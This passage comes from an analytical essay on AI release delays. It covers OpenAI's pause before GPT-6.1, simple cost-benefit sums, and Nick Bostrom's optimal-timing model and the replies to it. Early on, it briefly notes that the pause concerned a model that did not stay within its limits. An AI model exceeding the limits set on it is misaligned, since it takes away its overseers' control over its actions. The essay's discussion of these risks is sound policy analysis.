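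Critics probably still had some influence. Outsiders, including METR, had urged developers since 2023 to decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had never defined "critical", its managers could more easily have argued that Astra was safe enough. By late September a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating, so another accident would have had worse consequences for OpenAI. People outside the company cannot tell how much this affected the decision on GPT-6.1.

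The pauses are also weak evidence that caution deprives people of much. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, days after lifting the hold on its largest run. Customers will wait longer for GPT-6.1, but a model that does not stay within its limits would have had doubtful value to them.

### When is a delay worth it?

Let b be the benefit people lose by waiting and L the loss if something goes badly wrong. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than b/L.

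Suppose hospitals are about to adopt an AI system that would save 100 lives a month by spotting infections early. If they delayed it six months for more testing, 600 people it could have saved would die. But the system may have a hidden fault that would kill 30,000 people before anyone noticed. On average, the testing saves more lives than the delay loses if it lowers the chance of the fault by more than 2 percentage points (600/30,000). If it cuts the chance from 5% to 1%, it saves 1,200 lives on average, twice as many as the delay loses.

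The answer changes if the company wastes the time. If staff spend the six months on paperwork and the chance of disaster falls only to 4.5%, the delay saves 150 lives on average but loses 600. If they spend it making the system more powerful, the chance of disaster might rise. A critic who asks for a delay should therefore ask how the company will use the time.

The answer also depends on whose lives the decision-maker counts. Suppose all 600 patients live in one country, but hospitals around the world would copy the system, so that only 6,000 of the 30,000 deaths would occur there. A government that counts only its own citizens would need a reduction of 600/6,000, or 10 percentage points, to justify the delay. It would reject the delay even though the delay would save lives overall.

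Sometimes waiting is dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose existing AI could cause a disaster even while development is paused. Another month of research makes later development safer, but it also exposes everyone to the existing system's risk for a month longer. The delay is worthwhile if the research reduces risk by more than the extra month adds. Growing computing power complicates this comparison, because a developer that waits will have more of it when development resumes and may then move faster.

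### What does Bostrom's model recommend?

In 2026, Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence helped to alarm Musk and Altman, published the most developed argument for limiting delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could reverse aging.

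His simplest sum compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If death rates stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

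Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If t is negative, the model recommends launching immediately. Some of his results are:

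| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when research moves at a moderate speed. When research is very slow, launching early is usually better because waiting achieves so little. When it is very fast, a short wait is better because most of the work is soon done.

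The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay in the model is again zero.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He recommends moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly before full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario he models, where the system arrives in five years and starts with a 20% risk, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could also speed up the first five years, the best launch date in the model would be 3.7 years earlier than planned.

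Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. With that rate, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of the eight months in the table. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the best delay on Bostrom's own assumptions is probably years rather than months.

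Bostrom also lists ways that calls for a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. Development could move to military programs or less careful countries, or a temporary pause could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 looks a bit like this. Bostrom concedes that calls for a pause can do good even if they fail, for example by attracting money to safety research, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

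### How have people replied to Bostrom?

The main objection is that the model counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this startling from a philosopher who became known for arguing that future generations matter. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a small reduction in its probability can justify a long delay. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

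Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this view on its own, but thinks it worth studying as part of a more complicated ethics. He noted that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. That seems right. Few politicians would call extinction acceptable as long as everyone now alive had a pleasant life.

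Others would give the distant future little weight for a practical reason. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that nobody can predict the effects of today's choices over such long periods well enough to justify large sacrifices now. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of what society will be like in a million years, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, because we can safely predict that nobody will be alive afterward.

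Haggstrom's other objections apply even if only living people matter. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a 1,000-year life. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that one can work out the trade-offs of surgery and still leave the decision to the patient. With AI, however, a handful of companies would be making the decision for eight billion people.

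A company's leaders may also decide differently from the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from deploying AGI, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Company leaders could therefore launch earlier than a public that cares about its grandchildren would want.

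Haggstrom worries that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and feel encouraged to go faster. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had seen it by February. Clark (2026) summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading describes Bostrom's argument and doesn't prove that Clark agrees with it. Clark also noted that a pause might make sense at the very end, when Bostrom thinks extra time would do the most good.
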